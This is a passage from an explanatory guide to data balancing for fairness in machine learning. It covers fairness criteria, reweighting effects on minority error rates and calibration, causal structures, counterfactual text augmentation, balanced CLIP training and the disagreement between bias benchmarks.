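Balancing can make a classifier's errors more equal between groups, but it can also make them less equal, or equalise them by making one group's results worse. Much depends on what the developer means by fair. Three criteria are common:

- Demographic parity means that the classifier gives positive predictions to the same share of each group.
- Equalised odds means that every group has the same false negative rate (the share of true cases the classifier misses) and the same false positive rate (the share of non-cases it flags). Equal opportunity, a weaker version, requires only the first.
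- Calibration means that, of the people to whom a model assigns a risk of 30%, about 30% turn out to have the outcome, and likewise for every other risk.

These criteria conflict when groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who truly have the outcome. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people in group A and 100 of 1,000 in group B have a disease. A perfect test flags exactly those people, so it satisfies equalised odds but flags 20% of A and 10% of B. It could reach demographic parity only by missing sick people in A, flagging healthy people in B, or both.

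### Professions and tweets

Balancing works well when the developer wants equal opportunity and designs the weights for it. In *Balancing out Bias*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) kept each label's share of the dataset but gave every group equal total weight within each label. If 85 of 100 surgeons' biographies are about men, the usual formula, desired share divided by actual share, gives each of those a weight of 0.5/0.85, or 0.59, and each biography of a woman 0.5/0.15, or 3.33.

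They tested this on about 257,000 online biographies, using a classifier to predict which of 28 professions each person had. For each profession, they compared the share of men in it whom the classifier identified correctly with the same share for women. The gap in the table is the root mean square of these differences, an average that gives larger differences more weight.

| What the correction equalises | Method | Biographies used | Accuracy | Gap |
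|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Men and women overall | Reweighting | 257,000 | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Men and women within each profession | Down-sampling | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Men and women within each profession | Reweighting | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
| All combinations of gender and profession | Reweighting | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |
| All combinations of gender and profession | Down-sampling | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |

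Balancing gender across the whole dataset barely narrowed the gender gap, because the dataset was already nearly balanced overall and the imbalance lay within professions. Balancing gender within each profession cut the gap by about 40%, but only with down-sampling, which lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Making all 56 combinations of gender and profession equal narrowed the gap further but lowered accuracy far more, since it also gave rare professions as much influence as common ones.

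On a second task, predicting whether a tweet was happy or sad, balancing reduced the gap between tweets in African American English and Standard American English from 31.0 to 21.5 points and raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0%. The strongest rival method trained additional networks to remove information about dialect from the classifier's internal representations. It reduced the gap to 18.5 points but took more than 100 times as long to train.

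Han and colleagues also gave the tweet classifier the author's dialect as an input. On the unbalanced data, this led to a gap of 65.2 points because the classifier learned to guess sentiment from dialect. On the balanced data, the same input reduced the gap to 13.8 points. Once dialect no longer predicted the label, the classifier could use it to interpret each group's language.

However, the gap can shrink either because the classifier recognises more women surgeons or because it recognises fewer men surgeons.

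### More missed cases in a small group

Ionescu and colleagues measured who gains and loses in simulations where they knew every true label. In each of 3,000 runs, they generated 10,000 people, split them into training and test sets, and trained each classifier with and without the Kamiran and Calders weights, which make group and label independent.

In the most harmful setting, a minority made up 20% of the people and had a base rate of 13.5%, against 10% for the majority. Logistic regression missed 30.7% of the minority's true cases without weights and 36.8% with them. That is about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the minority, of whom about 1,350 are true cases.

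The weights improved the usual measures of fairness. The difference between the groups' shares of positive predictions fell from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points, and the difference between their false negative rates fell from 10.3 to 2.1. But about three-quarters of that second drop came from the classifier missing more cases in the minority.

Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points because the changes in missed cases nearly cancel out across the two groups. Among 10,000 people, the classifier misses about 16 more of the minority's roughly 270 cases and about 16 fewer of the majority's 800, where the false negative rate falls by about 2 points. A developer who looks only at accuracy would not see that missed cases had shifted from the majority to the minority.

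Weighting raised the minority's false negative rate for all six types of classifier, by 3.9 to 6.2 points. With a decision tree, the two groups' false negative rates differed by 0.3 points before weighting, and afterwards the minority's rate was 4.3 points higher.

### Why the weights have this effect

The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Under the Kamiran and Calders formula, a positive example from a group gets a weight of

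overall positive rate / group's positive rate,

and a negative example gets the same ratio for negative rates. In the simulation, the overall rate is 0.2 × 13.5% + 0.8 × 10% = 10.7%. The minority's positive examples therefore get a weight of 10.7/13.5, or 0.79, and its negative examples get 89.3/86.5, or 1.03. This multiplies the odds the model learns for every member of the minority by 0.79/1.03, or about 0.77, which lowers the log-odds by 0.26.

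The same calculation raises the majority's log-odds by about 0.08. The overall rate is always closer to the larger group's rate, so the smaller group's predictions have to move further.

| Size of the group with the higher rate | Its rate / the other group's rate | Shift in its log-odds | Rise in its false negative rate | More missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.5% / 10% | −0.26 | 6.1 points | 82 |
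| 50% | 13.5% / 10% | −0.16 | 3.6 points | 48 |
| 50% | 10% / 7% | −0.18 | 5.3 points | 53 |
| 80% | 10% / 7% | −0.07 | 2.0 points | 20 |

The damage also depends on how many true cases lie near the decision threshold, which explains the difference between the two middle rows.

The shift has the same effect as setting a different threshold for each group. The simulated classifiers flagged anyone with a predicted probability of at least 50%. Because the weights lower the minority's log-odds by 0.26, a minority member needs a true probability of 56.6% to be flagged, while a majority member needs only 48.1%. The weights produce these two thresholds without anyone choosing them, whereas a hospital that announced them would have to defend them.

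This arithmetic is exact only for a large sample and an unpenalized logistic regression that has the right form and includes group membership as an input. Ionescu and colleagues also made the other inputs independent of group. Clinical models often leave out race. Group differences then reach the model through related inputs, so the effects may be harder to predict.

### When the records miss cases

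Unlike the simulated labels, real ones are often wrong. Ionescu and colleagues acknowledge that the same weights may partly correct a harm if a group's cases are under-recorded. For example, members of racial and ethnic minorities in the United States are less likely to be screened and treated for postpartum depression, so medical records may show a lower rate than the true one.

Suppose the minority's true rate is again 13.5%, but doctors record only half its cases. The recorded rates are then 6.75% for the minority and 10% for the majority, or 9.35% overall. The weights raise the minority's rate in the training data to 9.35%, which is closer to the true rate but still well below it.

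The same formula would lower the minority's predicted risk in one situation and raise it in the other. The developer can't tell from the dataset alone whether a group's recorded rate is accurate. Checking that requires outside evidence, such as a study that screens everyone.

### Four causal structures

Unequal base rates are only one reason balancing can fail. A model can also still rely on a group, or on some other irrelevant factor, even when the weighted data shows no link between that factor and the label. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) uses causal graphs to explain when this happens. In these diagrams, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second.

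They studied joint balancing, which makes the factor and the label statistically independent, in four structures:

1. The label shapes the input, and one irrelevant factor is correlated with the label. The model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was small or large. A strip of red or blue noise at the top of the image served as the irrelevant factor.
2. The input shapes the label. The model had to predict whether readers found an Amazon review helpful, which depends on the text. The irrelevant factor was an artificial ending on common words, such as "thexxxx" or "theyyyy".
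3. The label shapes the input, but there is a second irrelevant factor that nobody balanced. The digit images also had a green cross in the left or right corner.
4. The label and the irrelevant factor jointly determine a feature of the input. The colour of the noise depended on both the digit and the factor.

The table shows accuracy on data like the training data, then on data without the misleading correlations. The last column shows the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and factor in the second kind of data.

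| Structure and training data | Accuracy, data like the training data | Accuracy, no misleading correlation | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unbalanced | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| 1, jointly balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| 2, only labels balanced | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| 2, jointly balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| 3, jointly balanced | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| 4, jointly balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

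Balancing the data clearly succeeded only for the first structure. The model no longer relied on the noise, and Schrouff and colleagues could not recover the noise's colour from the model's internal representations.

On the reviews, joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy by about 31 points, but accuracy on data like the training data was 8.4 points lower than with balanced labels alone. The 8.4-point gap overstates the loss, because the model trained on balanced labels got part of its 65.8% accuracy from the artificial endings. Without the misleading correlation, the jointly balanced model was slightly better. Balancing still caused a real loss, though, since models trained on unbalanced data with a penalty for giving different predictions to the two kinds of ending did better than models trained on balanced data with the same penalty.

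### How balancing can create a new link

The loss occurs because the text helps determine the label, so selecting reviews by label also selects them by text. Suppose half the reviews with each ending are detailed and half are brief. Readers find 90% of detailed reviews helpful if they have ending X and 50% if they have ending Y. For brief reviews, the figures are 50% and 10%. Overall, readers find 70% of X reviews and 30% of Y reviews helpful.

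Ending and helpfulness become independent if helpful X reviews and unhelpful Y reviews get a weight of 0.71 and the other two kinds get 1.67. But these weights also create a correlation between the ending and the text's level of detail, which were unrelated before. Detailed reviews now have 40% of the weight among X reviews and 60% among Y reviews.

Penalizing the model for using anything related to the ending would therefore also remove some of the useful information about detail. For this structure, Schrouff and colleagues recommend using the penalty without balancing the data first. More generally, they advise against combining balancing with other corrections by default, because a correction that suits the original data may not suit the balanced data.

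### The features nobody balanced

The third structure is probably the most common in practice, because a developer can balance only what somebody has labelled. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) illustrate it in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* with photographs of people cooking. Even if equal numbers of men and women cook, children may appear in many of the kitchen scenes, and a model may learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking. If children appear in 30% of the non-cooking photographs of women and 10% of those of men, and the model labels half of these photographs with children as cooking, it will make this mistake in 15% of the women's non-cooking photographs and 5% of the men's.

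To look for such effects, they trained a second classifier to guess a person's gender from the first model's outputs. They call its accuracy leakage, and 50% would mean that the guesses were no better than chance. They then added random errors to the correct labels until these matched the model's performance, and measured the leakage from those labels. They call the difference between the two figures bias amplification. It measures the gender information in the outputs that neither the labels nor random errors explain.

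| Dataset | Images | Leakage from correct labels | Leakage from the model | Bias amplification | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (objects), original | 22,826 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 9.9 | 53.8 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 42.9 |
| imSitu (actions), original | 24,301 | 68.3% | 76.9% | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0% | 74.8% | 21.6 | 33.9 |

Down-sampling removed nearly all the gender information from the labels but left bias amplification unchanged. It also discarded so many images that the models became much worse at their task.

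The models' total leakage did fall, by 7 points on COCO and 2 on imSitu, so the result is less bleak than the amplification column suggests. Part of the amplification may also come from the measurement method. The second classifier received the model's detailed numerical scores but only yes-or-no versions of the correct labels, and detailed scores can carry more information. Leakage also doesn't prove unequal treatment, since a model's scores can reveal gender even if it makes no more mistakes about women. Still, the experiment shows that a dataset with no visible link between gender and label can produce a model whose outputs remain closely related to gender.

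Wang and colleagues had more success with adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict gender from the model's internal representations while the model learns representations that make this harder. On the original COCO images, this reduced bias amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points, while the F1 score fell only from 53.8 to 52.5.

### Features that mix group and label

In the fourth structure, one feature depends on both the label and the irrelevant factor. Schrouff and colleagues give the example of a bear's fur, whose colour depends on both the bear's species and its habitat. Balancing the data across species and habitat doesn't separate their effects on fur colour.

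In the experiment, the noise was blue if the digit was large, if the factor had the value 1, or both. Red noise therefore appeared only with small digits. Balancing gives all four combinations of digit size and factor equal influence, but red noise still appears only with small digits. In the test images, the noise no longer depended on the digit, so a model that had learned to classify digits with red noise as small would get every large digit with red noise wrong. This is consistent with the worst-group accuracy of 0.0%. Penalizing the model when its predictions for images with the same label varied with the factor markedly improved worst-group accuracy. In the third structure, the same penalty made the results worse, apparently because the model switched to relying entirely on the green cross.

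Developers of real systems rarely know the causal graph, but they can use such differences as a test. Schrouff and colleagues tried this on CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for predicting hair colour. Joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31% to 67%, still far below the overall accuracy of 84%. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet helped only a little, so poor representations were probably not the main problem. Applying the penalty to unbalanced data lowered worst-group accuracy to 15%. They concluded that another unbalanced attribute was probably affecting the results, though they could not identify it.

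### What happens to predicted risks

Balancing also affects calibration. Many developers balance positive and negative labels because the outcome is rare, and the model then overestimates the risk. If 10% of patients have a disease and the developer balances the labels to 50/50, each positive example counts nine times as much as each negative one. This multiplies the predicted odds by nine. A patient with a true risk of 10% gets a prediction of 50%, and one with a true risk of 20% gets 69%.

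The correction reverses the multiplication. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, gives a formula for any pair of rates, which is equivalent to

correct log-odds = predicted log-odds + ln(true odds of the outcome / odds in the balanced data).

If the true rate is 10% and the balanced rate is 50%, the odds are 1/9 and 1, so the developer adds ln(1/9), or −2.2, to the model's intercept, the constant in its formula. This corrects a prediction of 69% to 20%. Because only the intercept changes, the ranking of patients stays the same.

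van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, provide a check on this arithmetic. They trained logistic regressions on simulated patients and on 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian or nearby tumour, and measured how much they would have to add to the predicted log-odds to make the average risk correct. The middle column below comes from the formula.

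| Share with the outcome | Correction the formula predicts | Correction needed after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (simulated) | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 19% (tumour data) | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| 10% (simulated) | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% (simulated) | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Models trained without balancing needed almost no correction, and balancing did not improve how well models ranked patients by risk. On the tumour data, the probability that a model gave a woman with cancer a higher risk than a woman without it was 79% to 80% with every method. Referring every woman with a predicted risk of 30% or more to a specialist centre implies a certain trade-off between missed cancers and unnecessary referrals. By that trade-off, using the models trained on balanced data to decide referrals would have done more harm than referring nobody.

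Instead of using the formula, a developer can estimate the intercept from the original, unbalanced data. In the simulations, this almost completely corrected the average predicted risk, except in one setting where down-sampling had left about 25 cases to estimate the effects of 24 variables.

### Does the damage extend beyond logistic regression?

Later studies mostly confirm it. In *Tipping the Balance* (2026), Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues retrained clinical models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. Oversampling, down-sampling and adding SMOTE's artificial examples did not systematically improve how the models ranked patients, and generally made predicted risks less accurate. For undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of participants had, oversampling left one model's ranking unchanged but increased the mean squared error of its predicted risks from 0.027 to 0.162. Intharah and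 colleagues describe a 2024 study of 1,566 models on four health databases with similar results. They also searched 76 papers on SMOTE and found none that used a calibration measure to evaluate a method.

Liu found much less damage in models that combine many decision trees. Average calibration error over five datasets, where 0 is perfect, was 0.052 without a correction, 0.058 with weights, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.064 with oversampling. Only down-sampling did serious harm, raising the error to 0.186. One likely reason is that weights and copies of examples have less effect on models that fit their training examples closely, as over-parameterised networks do. In one of their datasets, Andersen and colleagues also found that oversampling barely changed the risk errors of a random forest, while down-sampling increased them from 0.016 to 0.118.

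Liu attributes the worst result, an error of 0.395 on a dataset with 34 positive examples, mainly to the tiny sample that remained after down-sampling. The evidence for this is weak because the comparison model trained on an equally small sample that was also balanced. The test therefore could not separate the effect of sample size from the effect of balancing. A small sample with the original 1.4% of positives would have been more informative.

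The formula did not significantly change SMOTE's calibration error, which went from 0.090 to 0.096 in one type of model. The formula assumes that balancing changes only how common positive examples are, but SMOTE's artificial examples probably also change what positive examples look like. Fitting a correction curve to real, held-out examples reduced the error to 0.026. This may not always be enough. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues, summarised by Andersen and colleagues, some miscalibration remained after standard recalibration.

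Recalibration can undo gains in group fairness. The Kamiran and Calders weights lowered the minority's log-odds by 0.26 in the simulation, so recalibrating each group separately would add the 0.26 back and reverse the gain in demographic parity. Where balancing has stopped a model from using a shortcut, as with the first set of digit images, recalibration preserves that benefit. Weights that only equalise group sizes should cause less trouble, because they don't change each group's rate of positive labels.

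### Changing the threshold instead

Many developers balance labels because a model with a threshold of 50% misses most cases of a rare outcome. On the tumour data, the uncorrected logistic regression found 31% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96% of the women without cancer. Balancing changed these figures to roughly 70% and 75%. Lowering the threshold to 19.2%, the share of cancers in the training data, had about the same effect and kept the predicted risks accurate.

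A developer can use the same idea to make a classifier fairer between groups, by training on the original data and then choosing a separate threshold for each group so that the false negative rates match. In the simulation by Ionescu and colleagues, the uncorrected model missed 30.7% of the minority's cases and about 41% of the majority's. Lowering only the majority's threshold until it also missed 30.7% would find about 100 more cases per 10,000 members of the majority, without missing any more in the minority. It would also produce more false alarms. Near a risk of 50%, each additional case found adds about one false alarm, and this number rises as the threshold falls. Ionescu and colleagues suggest such thresholds but did not test them.

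The main objection to separate thresholds is that two people with the same predicted risk can get different decisions because they belong to different groups. A threshold sets how many false alarms are acceptable for each case found. At 10%, for example, doctors accept up to nine unnecessary treatments for every necessary one. If the predicted risks are accurate, a common threshold applies the same trade-off to everyone, while separate thresholds do not. But the Kamiran and Calders weights also implicitly applied different thresholds, 56.6% and 48.1%, in a way that was harder to notice and made the minority's results worse.

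With separate thresholds, the system also needs data on each person's group when it makes a decision, whereas most balancing methods need those data only for training. Changing the thresholds can't improve a model's ability to tell cases from non-cases, so a model that has learned a shortcut needs different training. If a model's scores for one group are no better than chance, a threshold that finds 70% of that group's cases will also flag 70% of its healthy members.

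Error rates are also hard to estimate for small groups. In a test set of 3,000 people like those in the simulation, the minority would have about 600 members and 81 true cases. An estimate of its false negative rate would typically be off by about 5 percentage points, so a threshold that seems to equalise the two groups' rates on one test set may leave a considerable gap on another.

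## Do balanced corpora produce less biased language and image models?

Balancing a corpus readily changes how often a model mentions or depicts a group, but it has a weaker effect on what the model associates with the group, such as particular jobs. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) call a skew in the first representation bias and a skew in the second association bias. They asked Imagen, Google's image generator, for a manager talking to a secretary. In the sample they show, the managers are men and the secretaries are women. Such pictures contain equal numbers of men and women, so counting people would not reveal the association bias.

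### Why equal counts can leave stereotypes in place

Suppose a corpus has 8,000 sentences about men and 2,000 about women. Engineers appear in 10% of the sentences about men and 2% of those about women. Nurses appear in 1% of the sentences about men and 5% of those about women. The table shows women's share of the sentences after different corrections.

| Correction | All sentences | Engineers | Nurses |
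|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% | 56% |
| Equal weight for each group | 50% | 17% | 83% |
| Rewriting 37.5% of men's sentences to be about women | 50% | 40% | 72% |
| Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Weighting by gender gives all sentences about women the same weight, so engineers still appear in 2% of them. Women remain rare among engineers, and their share of nurses rises. Balancing gender and job jointly would make women 50% of each job, but each of the 40 sentences about women engineers would need a weight of 10.5.

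The last two rows are forms of counterfactual data augmentation, which swaps words that identify a group, so that "he is an engineer" becomes "she is an engineer". The two-sided form keeps both sentences, while the one-sided form replaces the original. Like oversampling, the method gives a scarce group more influence, but it uses new sentences instead of repeated ones. Those sentences describe women the way the corpus describes men, so they add no information about how women's lives differ.

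### Rewriting half a million sentences

Görge and colleagues used the one-sided form on their 50-million-token dataset. With a list of 142 pairs of gendered words, they found about 592,000 male and 235,000 female words in 510,000 sentences. Male words made up 71.6% of these, giving an imbalance score of 0.216, which for two groups is the distance from an equal split. They first removed 13,452 strongly stereotyped sentences, then compared two ways of swapping words.

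The simple method swapped words in eligible sentences with 50% probability. The more careful method skipped sentences with political or historical content and calculated how many swaps it needed. A language model chose most of the replacement words and checked the grammar and facts of the result. One person then reviewed 100 decisions by each method, including decisions to leave a sentence unchanged.

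| Attribute | Original imbalance | Simple swaps: imbalance / correct decisions | Checked swaps: imbalance / correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.216 | 0.121 / 40% | 0.080 / 77% |
| Age | 0.355 | 0.054 / 23% | 0.334 / 78% |
| Religion | 0.409 | 0.217 / 6% | 0.378 / 46% |

For gender, the careful method came closer to balance with 80,000 rewritten sentences than the simple method did with 190,000. The simple method probably overshot. If it changed half the male words to female ones, women would have about 64% of the mentions. The score doesn't show which group is mentioned more.

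The careful method found few sentences it could safely change for age or religion. A pronoun is often incidental to a sentence's meaning, but writers tend to mention religion only when it matters. Changing "church" to "mosque" in a report about a particular building usually makes the report false. Counterfactual text therefore works much better for gender than for religion, where developers may have to find more real text or accept the imbalance.

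### How much of the improvement came from balancing?

The researchers then fine-tuned three language models on the gender-balanced text: a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

Fine-tuning on any text changes a model, so comparing a model fine-tuned on balanced text with the original can't isolate the effect of balancing. Görge and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned each model on a similar amount of unbalanced text from the same dataset. The table gives the results for the largest model.

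| Test | Ideal score | Original model | Unbalanced text | Simple swaps | Checked swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 50% | 64.1% | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| BBQ | 0 | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| RedditBias | 0 | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| HONEST | 0 | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| HellaSwag (general ability) | 100% | 60.0% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.6% |

Both balanced versions look less biased than the original model on all four bias tests, but the model trained on unbalanced text did better than either on three of the four. Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from fine-tuning itself, as did the loss of general ability. Results for the smaller models were also mixed. Görge and colleagues note that many earlier studies compared a balanced model only with the original one, so those studies may have credited balancing with improvements it did not cause.

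Balancing did have an effect in a more specific test. The researchers had each model complete sentences such as "The nurse is a" 100 times for each of 20 jobs, ten stereotypically female and ten stereotypically male. The table shows women's share of the gendered words in the completions, calculated from the researchers' scores.

| Model | Jobs | Original model | Unbalanced text | Checked swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
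| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Stereotypically female | 78% | 85% | 95% |
| | Stereotypically male | 36% | 29% | 65% |
| Llama, 1 billion | Stereotypically female | 73% | 72% | 87% |
| | Stereotypically male | 25% | 19% | 51% |
| Llama, 8 billion | Stereotypically female | 71% | 60% | 74% |
| | Stereotypically male | 21% | 20% | 47% |

For stereotypically male jobs, the two Llama models' completions became nearly balanced, while Qwen3's went from mostly male to mostly female. For stereotypically female jobs, all three models moved further from balance. This happened because the swaps turned men into women in sentences about every job, but never the reverse. In the invented corpus above, engineers likewise moved towards 50% and nurses moved away from it.

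The associations weakened somewhat. In the 8-billion model, the gap between the two kinds of job was 40 percentage points after training on unbalanced text and 27 after training on balanced text. In the other two models, it shrank by about a third and just under a half. So the balanced text mainly made the models mention women more often, whatever the job, and only partly weakened the link between gender and job. Two-sided swaps might weaken it further, but the researchers avoided them because they would have made the dataset much larger.

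### Balancing images and their captions

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 versions of CLIP on a billion image–caption pairs each. Their balancing method gives every pair a probability of staying in the dataset. Let s be 1 if a pair shows or mentions a woman and 0 otherwise, let y be 1 if it involves a certain occupation, and let π be the target share of women. With the probabilities as weights, the method tries to bring two averages close to zero:

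average of (s − π), and average of (s − π) × y.

The first condition makes women's overall share equal to π. The second makes their share within the occupation equal to π, because pairs without the occupation contribute nothing to the average. The method applies such conditions to all occupations and groups at once, and groups may overlap. It also keeps the probabilities as even as possible to limit how much data it discards, which was about 10% in these experiments.

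To measure representation bias, the researchers showed each model 8,000 varied photographs and compared the average probabilities it gave to the labels "man" and "woman". When nothing in a picture indicates gender, a model should favour neither. To measure association bias, they compared the probabilities each model gave to occupations when shown images of men and women. Balancing the data reduced both biases, and the models remained about as good at telling men from women. Using more unbalanced data didn't help, and training on it for longer made the associations stronger.

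A model might still link pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery, which appears with men elsewhere in the data. The researchers therefore tried to make gender independent of 42 more items, such as briefcases, helmets and computers. This reduced representation bias further, but association bias was worse than when they balanced occupations alone, probably because the method couldn't satisfy all the conditions at once and so met the ones for occupations less closely.

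Models trained on balanced data were better at classifying images but worse at retrieval (finding the right caption for an image or the reverse). Balancing had removed about a quarter of the detected adults from the data. Few images in the main classification test show people, but about 40% of the images in COCO, a retrieval test, have captions that mention them. Randomly discarding pairs with people also improved classification and worsened retrieval. The decline in retrieval therefore came from having fewer people in the data rather than a more equal mix of them.

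This cost is avoidable. In a later comparison, the researchers first removed pairs whose caption fitted the image poorly, then trained SigLIP, a newer model of the same type, on ten billion examples. They tested whether the model matched an occupation, such as nurse, to a picture of a man or a woman. The gap is the largest difference, across occupations, between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

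| Measure | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap, FairFace (faces) | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| Largest gap, UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| Largest gap, MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |
| Correct ImageNet class, without examples | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Correct COCO caption among the top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |

Quality improved slightly on both tasks, but most of the association remained. The model chose one gender 69% of the time before balancing (a gap of 38.8 points) and 65% of the time after.

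### Training language models on balanced text from the start

Few researchers pre-train a language model several times to compare corpora, because it takes so much computing time. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) cut that time from over 500 hours on a graphics processor to about 30 by using small models similar to BERT and a corpus of about 100 million words. Male terms made up 2.07% of the corpus and female terms 1.03%. The researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered term, which made the corpus 59% larger.

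Balancing clearly reduced the model's score on two stereotype tests, and the result was consistent across runs with four random starting points. As a control, the researchers duplicated the same number of randomly chosen sentences. That caused a similar loss in language ability but only a small reduction in bias, so the swapped words caused most of the improvement. In another experiment, a language model rewrote the corpus, randomly changing the gender and race of the people mentioned. This reduced bias more than simple swaps did and slightly improved language ability.

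Removing toxic and hateful sentences, 3.39% of the corpus, also reduced bias significantly, while removing the same number of harmless sentences did not. The experiment provides stronger evidence for balancing than the fine-tuning results do, but it used small models that fill in missing words. Two-sided swaps equalise group counts and associations at the same time, so the experiment can't show what equal counts alone would achieve.

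Evidence about large models is mostly correlational. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent gender of people in nearly 200 million image regions from a public dataset. About 42% showed men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed. For each of more than 2,000 words for people, such as "sailor", they calculated women's share of the images with that word in the caption. They then generated 100 images per word with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Women's share in the dataset explained about 64% of the variation between words in women's share of the generated images. The figure was usually similar for CLIP models.

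The link is strong, but balancing wouldn't necessarily remove 64% of the bias, because the figure describes differences between words and would stay the same if the model added an equal surplus of men to every word. The same audit found associations that equal group sizes wouldn't correct. For example, people who looked Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related words about three times as often as their share of the dataset would suggest.

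Other work also suggests that simple counts don't fully explain bias. In *Rewriting History* (2025), Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues swapped pronouns in pre-training documents that mention certain professions, then repeated that part of the training. They conclude that current methods for finding the relevant documents don't fully account for a model's biases. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) reports that speech-translation models don't closely follow each term's most common gender in their training data.

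### Can fine-tuning reverse what pre-training taught?

Representation bias depends mostly on the data used last in training. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues switched some CLIP models from original to balanced data, or the reverse, partway through training. Even when the second dataset supplied only the last 10% of the examples, it largely determined whether the model favoured "man" or "woman". Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last. The team therefore recommends balancing the data from the start.

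Conversely, a developer who balances the pre-training data but then fine-tunes on unbalanced data may lose much of the improvement in representation.

In those experiments, however, the last 10% was 100 million image–caption pairs, far more than most fine-tuning uses. Görge and colleagues trained on 187 million tokens (ten passes through 18.7 million), about 0.001% of the 15 trillion used to pre-train Llama 3. This raised women's share of completions for stereotypically male jobs from 21% to 47% in the largest model, but didn't remove the difference between jobs. Görge and colleagues suggest that deleting stereotypes from a small dataset doesn't make a model unlearn them, because the model also needs enough examples that contradict them. For their models, these would include men in stereotypically female jobs.

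### How far do bias benchmarks agree?

Part of the uncertainty comes from the tests, which measure different things, so a model can improve on one without improving on the others. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model finds a stereotyped sentence more likely than a nearly identical one that reverses the stereotype. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers multiple-choice questions. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) describes WinoBias as a test of whom a pronoun refers to. HONEST measures hurtful language in completions.

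Similar bias tests can rank the same models differently. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, compared the gender parts of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which both measure a preference for stereotyped sentences. They used each test to rank BERT-type models, including several that other researchers had tried to make less biased. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.325, which was not statistically significant. A developer could therefore choose a different correction depending on the test.

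One reason was that StereoSet contains mostly stereotypes about personality, such as men being brutes, while CrowS-Pairs contains more about behaviour, such as wives washing dishes. Correcting faulty sentences raised the correlation to 0.447, and balancing the types of stereotype as well raised it to 0.667. So the mix of examples matters in a test for much the same reason as in a training set, though this evidence covers only two tests and an older type of model.

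An overall score can also hide opposite errors. In the occupation test, women's share for the original 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 71% for one set of jobs and 21% for the other, so the average of 46% looks nearly balanced. After training on balanced text, the average rose to 61%, which looks worse, but the gap between the two sets of jobs narrowed from 50 points to 27.

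## What if group labels are missing, wrong or restricted by law?

Nearly all the corrections described so far require the developer to know which group each example belongs to. OpenAI's weights, which came from a classifier that compared filtered and unfiltered images, are an exception. A web page may name its author, but it seldom gives the author's age, ethnicity or first language. Developers therefore have to guess, and wrong guesses weaken the correction. European Union law also limits how they may use some of this information.

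### What developers use instead

*SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes clues that appear directly in the data, such as pronouns, from clues that a model must infer, such as a person's age in a photograph. Inferred clues carry over any bias in the model that produced them. The table lists common clues.

| Clue | What it indicates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "woman" or "rabbi" | Whom a text mentions | The text may describe people in other words |
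| Name | Likely gender or origin | Jordan can be a man or a woman |
| Web address or publisher's country | Where a source is based | The author may live elsewhere |
| Dialect | Whether a text resembles a group's way of writing | Many members of the group write in the standard language |
| Appearance in an image | How a person looks to a classifier | People may describe themselves differently |
| Self-description | What authors state about themselves | Most authors state nothing, and the rest may be untypical |

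Word lists are the simplest method. Görge and colleagues had a language model propose words for each group, and people checked the most relevant ones. They rejected words that are only associated with a group, such as "nurse" for women, and all personal names, since someone called Markus may not be Christian. These strict rules prevent false matches but miss some mentions. In "She is a woman. They are known to be bad drivers", the second sentence contains the stereotype but no word from the list. The lists also miss insults used in place of "women", so they may undercount hostile text in particular.

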